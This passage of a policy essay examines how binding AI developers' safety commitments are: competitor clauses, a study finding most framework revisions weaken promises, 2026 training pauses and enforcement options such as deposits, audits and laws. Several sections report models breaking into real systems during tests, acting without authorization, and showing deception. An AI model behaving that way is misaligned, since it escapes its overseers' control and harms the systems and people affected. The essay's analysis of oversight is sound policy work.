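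| Policy | Default | How rivals can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Required safeguards or a pause | A rival without equivalent safeguards could let Anthropic lower its own |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | Existing safeguards, with no general promise to pause | A clear lead, or proof that all rivals are careful, can require a delay |
| OpenAI since April 2025 | Required safeguards, and a halt to development at the Critical level | A rival without comparable safeguards can let OpenAI lower its own, with a public announcement |

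The default matters most when nobody knows much about the rivals, which is most of the time. In that situation, OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's allows the company to continue. OpenAI also has to announce that it is using its clause, so outsiders can object. Anthropic has to explain itself, by comparing its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its risk report, only if it admits that the industry's models pose a high risk and defends its own partly by comparison with them.

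Under OpenAI's clause, the company itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether overall risk would rise, so a determined management could probably satisfy the conditions. The 2025 framework was still the latest published version when Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected all the companies' frameworks for a September 2026 study. But OpenAI was rewriting it that summer, and the competitor clause may be changed or removed.

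If two companies adopted Anthropic's clauses, they could easily end up waiting for each other. Each would have to be careful only once it had proof that the other was, and neither would have to provide that proof first. The outcome would be stable whether both companies were careful or neither was. Clauses like these help most when companies can check each other's safeguards, and do very little otherwise.

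### How often the written commitments weaken

Anthropic's rewrite got a lot of attention, but companies often revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies, and recorded whether the newer version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each one. A relocated commitment appears only in another document or in a list of recommendations.

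Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The percentage was the same when relocations were left out. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow.

| Revision | Changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment | Changes that strengthened one | New commitments |
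|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, only about 48% of all material changes were weakening. The 75% figure is more useful to someone who relied on a particular promise, since a new promise about something else does little to replace it. The additions also matter when judging whether the frameworks as a whole are getting weaker, although a new commitment to publish a report may not make up for a lost commitment to pause.

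Zhu then checked whether each company told readers about the changes in its own account of a revision. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and the other four were all from xAI, which published none. In the eight accounts, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. This includes changes that they described only vaguely, for example by mentioning a type of commitment without saying that it had become weaker. They gave no indication of 30% of the material changes.

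Companies also failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For instance, OpenAI made its early promise to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, but left this out of its twelve-item list of changes. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments in February, but did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

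The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. An Anthropic Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Claude models also ran the checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments, they classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakening, compared with 85% in Zhu's final codes for the same sample. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The finding that most changes weaken commitments is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

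The study also can't show why the companies made these changes. Some probably removed rules that didn't work, and others may have wanted to avoid a burden. A weaker policy doesn't prove that a company acts less safely. But anyone judging a restriction that depends on a company's published policy should compare the versions directly, because the company's summary of the changes will probably omit something important.

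### When a commitment did change behavior

Anthropic's old policy worked at least once. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It wasn't certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. But since October 2024 the policy had required it to show that a model was still far enough from each threshold, and it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk was low.

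Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests to comply with a written commitment. It might have built them anyway, but the commitment seems to have pushed the company to spend money on safety before anyone had suffered harm.

The safeguards were a moderate burden, which Anthropic describes as reasonable, and they did not require the company to stop selling the model. The promise it removed nine months later could have required that. One kept promise and one abandoned promise can't establish a rule, but they fit the competitive argument fairly well, since a company can absorb the burden of a filter much more easily than the loss of a flagship model.

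### The pauses of summer 2026

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused two kinds of work on unreleased models that summer. It stopped cybersecurity tests run by outside parties after models broke into real computer systems during such tests, and it briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

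Most training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Some high-risk training environments remained off until staff could review them by hand or improve the monitoring. This was a sensible condition for turning them back on, but it had no deadline. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July to an error in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access.

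Managers appear to have chosen these pauses. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop training after such an incident, and OpenAI's two-week pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face also appears to have been voluntary. Both companies were responding to public embarrassments, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either would do about a problem known only to its own staff.

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it for the pauses. Employees are hard to replace, so their trust may be one of the more valuable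 kinds for a developer to keep.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

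This is stronger evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had caused a public incident. The delay also had a commercial cost, although OpenAI was still selling the earlier Astra model and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that can replace a faulty model within about two months loses much less by shelving it than a company with nothing else to sell.

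It is less clear whether a prior commitment required the decision. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for its most capable models, and the company had treated alignment training as the main defense when it released the first Astra. On that reading, a model that failed its alignment tests lacked a required safeguard. But OpenAI described the problem as a failure to meet its own standards, and the decision depended on how its staff interpreted the results. The framework may have made it easier for them to say no, but it probably didn't force them to.

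### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several measures at once, which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) partly ran together. They covered different stages of a model's life:

| Measure | What ends it |
|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model (the first and largest stage of training) | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
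| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse |
| Limits on employees' use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days |

Amodei calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalize them later. The training delay gave Anthropic at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Neither competitor clause seems to have required the delay, given the narrow leads he describes.

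The release pause comes closest to an if-then commitment. Anthropic found that its misuse filters were below the standard it thought more capable models needed, so it held the models back. Its policy requires it to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but its managers set the higher standard for themselves. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to keep safety measures in step with the pace of development. A competitor could not tell from Amodei's announcement how good the filters had to be, so it couldn't tell whether Anthropic had lifted the pause too soon.

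The commercial damage was hard to see at first. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares closed up 15.9% that day. This counts against the idea that investors always punish caution, but one day's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public eleven days earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also notes rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might have excited investors.

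### How much the November measures slow things down

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model-based forecast by the AI Futures Project that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

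The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply again with each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates all come from one uncertain model of events that haven't happened.

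The estimate also covers only the delay in capabilities. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment, and better protection against theft would be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. But the estimate weakens one defense of voluntary delays. A company may accept a short delay partly because it changes so little, in which case its acceptance is poor evidence that it would accept a long one.

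A LessWrong commenter using the name Archimedes asked whether the training delay was a sacrifice at all, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for their later training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. The staff transfer is stronger evidence of a sacrifice, because the people moved can't do both jobs. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

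Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, which seems to fit the record here. Anthropic chose to hold back in August and November, both within nine months of withdrawing the promise that might have forced it to.

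The 14-day wait will be the easiest of the November measures to check, because it has a fixed length and should apply to every new frontier model. Anthropic loses little by waiting while its existing models are nearly as useful for research as the new one. It will lose more when a new model is much better and a rival is already using something similar. Anthropic has called the wait an experiment, so the company could end it then without breaking any promise.

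## Ways to make the commitment harder to abandon

Anthropic could make its 14-day wait harder to drop by giving someone else a say in whether it ends, or by arranging to lose something if it ends early. The table lists several ways developers can bind themselves like this, in rough order of strength, though a well-drafted contract can bind a company more tightly than a vague law.

| Means | What the developer loses by breaking its word | Who can enforce it | Easiest escape |
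|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every change | Reputation | Nobody directly | Change the text and accept the criticism |
| Consent of a board or trust | The support of its directors or trustees | The board or trust | Replace the members or change their powers |
| Contract with money at stake | A fixed sum | The other party, through the courts | Deny that a breach happened |
| Agreement among rivals | The rivals' restraint, plus any agreed penalty | The other developers | Cheat in secret |
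| Law | Fines, or the right to sell the model | A regulator or court | Lobby for a change, or keep the activity outside the law |

### Publishing every change

A broken promise damages a developer's reputation only if people notice, and Zhu's measurements suggest that they often won't. While collecting companies' frameworks, Zhu found nine files that a company had replaced with altered text under the same version label or at the same web address.

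Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change, because a company can justify a revision at length without revealing what it revised. A marked-up copy is the most complete way to show the changes. Anthropic published one when it moved from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.1, and it marked all five material changes to the 61 commitments. Two of the five were not clear from the company's written summaries. Readers also need a list, because a marked-up copy doesn't show which edits matter.

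Nobody can force a developer to keep a promise that it has openly changed. Groups such as The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, can only publicize the change. A developer that prefers a week of criticism to another month of restriction will still lift the restriction.

A notice period for rule changes would help. If changes took effect 90 days after publication, a developer couldn't loosen a 60-day restriction by rewriting the rules halfway through. It could still delete the notice period, but that would be much harder to present as a routine change.

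### The consent of a board or trust

A developer can also promise not to loosen a restriction without someone else's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve certain risk reports, and the company could also require its approval to end a restriction. An executive who restored access without approval would then be breaking company rules, and the directors could dismiss them.

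This works only if the people who give consent are secure in their positions. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. That protects the company against a reckless trust, but shareholders are also the most likely to want a profitable model back.

Even a board with full legal authority may not be able to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. Although that dispute wasn't about restricting a model, a board that shut down its company's best-selling product could face similar pressure from employees who own shares.

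Trustees who hear about a restriction only from managers will probably approve whatever the managers propose. The external reviewer should therefore report directly to the trustees.

### Contracts and forfeited money

In the first example of time inconsistency, a developer had promised to shut down a suspect model after 30 days, but could save $18 million by breaking that promise. Suppose it had deposited a sum F, in millions of dollars, with an independent agent, and that a breach would lead to forfeiture with probability q. The developer does better to keep its promise if

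qF > 18.

With q at 60%, F has to exceed $30 million. A $40 million deposit would be enough, and tying it up for 30 days at 5% interest would cost an honest developer only about $160,000, while the promise is worth millions if the regulator believes it. Larch's developer had more to gain from breaking its word, about $94 million, so its deposit would have to exceed $157 million.

American regulators use deposits like this for coal mines. Under a 1977 law, a company must post a bond before it starts surface mining, which the regulator can use to restore the land if the company doesn't. Some states let large companies guarantee their own bonds without setting any money aside. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, and the states then had to negotiate for protection they thought they already had. For this reason, an AI developer should hand over the money in advance.

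A private contract may also be hard to enforce. American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for a breach only if it reasonably estimates the other party's loss, not if it is meant to punish. If a developer misses a promised shutdown and nothing bad happens, the other party may have no loss to show. A law authorizing the deposit, like the mining law, would avoid this problem.

The other party to the contract also has to want the developer to keep its promise. Most customers want the model to stay available, so they would overlook a missed shutdown. An insurer that pays for harm done by the model has a much better reason to enforce the contract. It could refuse to cover any harm that occurs after the developer breaks the restriction. The developer would then probably argue about whether it had broken the restriction, so the contract needs a trigger that people can count or date.

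### Agreements among rivals

An agreement among rivals directly addresses the fear of losing customers to a less careful company. In the earlier example of two developers with misused models, a developer earned $30 million if both restricted their models and $40 million if only the rival did. A $15 million penalty for breaking an agreement would keep a developer in it if it trusted the rival to comply. If it expected the rival to cheat, complying would cost it $60 million, so it would rather pay the penalty. The agreement therefore depends on each company being able to check what the other is doing.

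The idea gained support in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarized his plan as three steps. AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez.

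Anthropic took the first step alone by offering outside evaluators what Nolan (2026) described as permanent access in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The second step, which would bind its rivals, is much less developed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it. If so, nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to pace.

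In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei's concern may still be sincere, but rivals have a reason to want someone else to write the rule.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is the signed agreement that comes closest. It recommends four layers of controls and audits, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Perez notes that it contains nothing about halting a system. A company that ignored it would lose some goodwill in Washington but face no legal penalty.

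### How rivals could check each other

The most detailed plan for joint restraint came in August 2026 from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modeled Anthropic's training delay. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options:

| Option | Example of the limit | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That no training is taking place |
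| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | What the chips are doing, and whether the company publishes its safety work |
| Older models only | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Whether any work with newer models counts as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Less than a 1% chance each month of human extinction or permanent loss of control | The company's whole operation, from which they estimate the risk |

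The plan assumes the federal government would enforce these limits, though the group thinks an agreement among companies might be enough for some. Auditors would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. If the penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might even be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power.

The first three limits are fairly easy to check. The fourth depends on the assessors' judgment, and the group worries that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes, since nobody could prove that a judgment was biased. The example limit is also extremely loose. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%. The group acknowledges that the limit is very high, but thinks companies might struggle to meet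 even that.

Fixed limits are cruder, however. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it should withdraw that model until there is a good remedy, which a limit on computing power doesn't require. Joint pacing would therefore supplement restrictions on individual models but couldn't replace them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a system in which each company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the user and the hours of chip time. The company would then sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had verified them. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on making AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and gives most of the freed computing power to its customers. Larsen and Dean concede that work on making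 AI more capable is hard to distinguish from other research.

The same records could help verify a partial restriction. Suppose two rivals agree to keep their newest models out of internal research for 30 days, and each has 100,000 chips. An auditor would expect each company's logs to cover 72 million chip-hours. If 2 million were missing, the company could have run almost 2,800 chips all month on unrecorded work. Broken or idle machines might explain the gap, but the company would have to show that they did. It could still cheat by renting chips through another firm, and whistleblowers would be most useful for detecting that.

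Auditors will also make mistakes. If five companies join an agreement and each has a 2% chance of a false accusation in any month, the chance of at least one within a year is about 70%. The AI Futures Project expects voluntary agreements to be very fragile, with one defection sending everyone back to racing. So an accusation alone should not release any company from its restrictions. The agreement could give a named auditor 14 days to confirm the breach and keep every restriction in place in the meantime. By contrast, Anthropic's current competitor clauses require a delay only if the company has good evidence about its rivals.

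Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because courts and regulators are very suspicious of competitors that agree to hold back their products. Companies could probably reduce this risk by getting the government's approval first.

### State laws on frontier models

Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is far shorter than the minimum of 60 days that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends for legislation. One likely reason is that a law would make Anthropic's rivals wait too, while a voluntary wait delays only Anthropic.

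California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

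Neither law lets anyone restrict a running model. But a developer could make an escalation trigger harder to abandon by writing it into its published framework, which it has a duty to follow. If it then ignored the trigger, California's attorney general could sue. The $1 million fine would be small, since half a day of partial restriction cost Larch's developer as much, but a public lawsuit over safety could do more damage.

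A developer could escape a promise by amending the framework or by leaving the promise out of it. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that follows California's wording closely, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. Zhu reports that the compliance document lists the changes in each of its four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list.

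South Korea gives officials more direct power. Under an older technology law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless there is good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no institution is set up to use it.

### Article 93 and Measure 4.2

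Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more power than either state law does. The European Commission can order a company to limit access to a general-purpose model, take it off the market or recall it. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue. If the company then offers measures to reduce a systemic risk (one that could affect the whole EU market), the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that wanted to bind itself could use this procedure to offer a trigger, a deadline and a default rule.

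If a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion refused to comply, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. That is far more than a 15-day shutdown would have cost Larch's developer. But if withdrawing a leading model cost $50 million a day, the company would lose $600 million in 12 days, and paying the fine might look cheaper than a longer withdrawal.

Perez notes that the power covers only a model's availability on the market. The Commission therefore probably couldn't have used it to restrict OpenAI's work on Astra before release.

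Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a signatory that hasn't determined that a model's systemic risks are acceptable must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must then improve its safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. Because the signatory makes this determination itself, it can avoid the measure by judging the risks acceptable. The Commission can examine that judgment and must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

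Most of the fixed deadlines in these rules concern paperwork:

| Rule | Fixed deadline | What happens to the model if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days to report an incident; 30 days to justify a changed framework | It keeps running |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours to report an incident | It keeps running |
| Article 93 | None | It stays on sale |
| Measure 4.2 | None | It stays restricted or unreleased only if the company hasn't judged the risk acceptable |

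None of the four sets an expiry date for a restriction. Article 79 comes closer to a timetable by giving a company 15 working days to correct a system, but that limit applies only after an authority has found a breach.

### Three bills in Congress

The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the system down. Some of these are partial restrictions. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would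 need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

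Under the MONITOR Act's clear default, a model without approval stays unreleased. That gives the developer a strong incentive to finish its tests, much as a complete clinical hold does for a drug company. But for a suspect model already on sale, the details to check in the final text of any of these bills are how long an order lasts, who must renew it, and what the developer must show to end it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, longer than many leading models stay in use.

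In November, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block both public releases and internal use of dangerous models, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because no one can measure the risk well. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm their negligence causes. Mowshowitz agrees, adding that liability is vital but not enough because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets are worth.

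### The automatic budget cuts of 2011

Lawmakers have also tried to bind themselves with automatic penalties. In August 2011, the US Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which set up a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to find large savings over the next ten years. If Congress didn't enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by January 2012, automatic cuts would follow, divided equally between defense and other programs. The law's supporters wanted the cuts to be so unpleasant for both parties that neither would let them happen.

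The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, but they began on March 1, 2013, and took about $85 billion from that year's budget. Hardly anyone had wanted them, but they took effect because stopping them required the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a replacement. If the law had required a new vote to start the cuts, they probably wouldn't have happened.

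The threat of cuts failed at its main purpose, which was to force a deal in Congress, because each party could blame the other and neither could avoid the cuts on its own. A developer facing an automatic shutdown can usually prevent it by finishing its investigation, so this kind of threat should work better on a single company than it did on Congress.

Congress soon began to soften the cuts. In April 2013, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers caused flight delays, and within about a week Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the delays. Cuts to preschool programs and medical research stayed in place that year. In December, Congress raised the spending limits by about $63 billion over two years. It raised them again in 2015, 2018 and 2019, the last time by more than $300 billion.

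A shutdown of a popular AI model could lose support in the same way, because millions of users would notice it and nobody could name the people it had protected. But the first broad relief from the budget cuts came nine months after they began, and a restriction on a suspect model may have to last only 60 days. An automatic rule could therefore serve its purpose before legislators agreed to weaken it.

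### The case against rigid rules

Rigid rules can do a lot of damage when the alarm is false. Suppose a law required a 30-day shutdown after any alarm like Larch's. Each shutdown would cost $300 million, and about 70% of the models would turn out to be sound. Even if investigators discovered on day 3 that a faulty test had caused the alarm, the developer would have to keep the model off for another 27 days. Some customers may also need the model for urgent work, such as repairing the software that runs a hospital.

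Developers not bound by the rule would also gain. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because it would progress more slowly without new American models to copy. The risk of losing that lead is a serious argument against a long national halt, but a much weaker one against restricting one company's model for 60 days. Domestic competition is a stronger argument against a short restriction, because a rival not bound by the rule could win over the restricted model's customers within weeks.

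The best approach is to allow exceptions but require an outsider to approve them, as American banking law does when a regulator wants to delay closing a failing bank. If 100 models set off alarms and only 30 are faulty, a rule with no exceptions would also shut down the 70 sound ones. A developer that could excuse itself would be tempted to do so nearly every time. If an outside reviewer instead excused 80% of the sound models and mistakenly excused 10% of the faulty ones, only 14 sound models would shut down, along with 27 of the 30 faulty ones.

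Those error rates are hypothetical, and a real reviewer could do much worse. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes plans that let a company proceed if it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and there will be heavy pressure to keep going. Westover therefore expects auditors to approve dangerous models.

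A reviewer considering an exception should answer a narrower question than whether the model is safe, such as whether the test that caused the alarm was faulty or whether a particular hospital needs access for another week. The restriction would continue until the reviewer decided, and the exception would cover only the stated users and dates. The reviewer would publish the reason for each exception, and a developer that asked for a third one in a year would need a second reviewer to agree.
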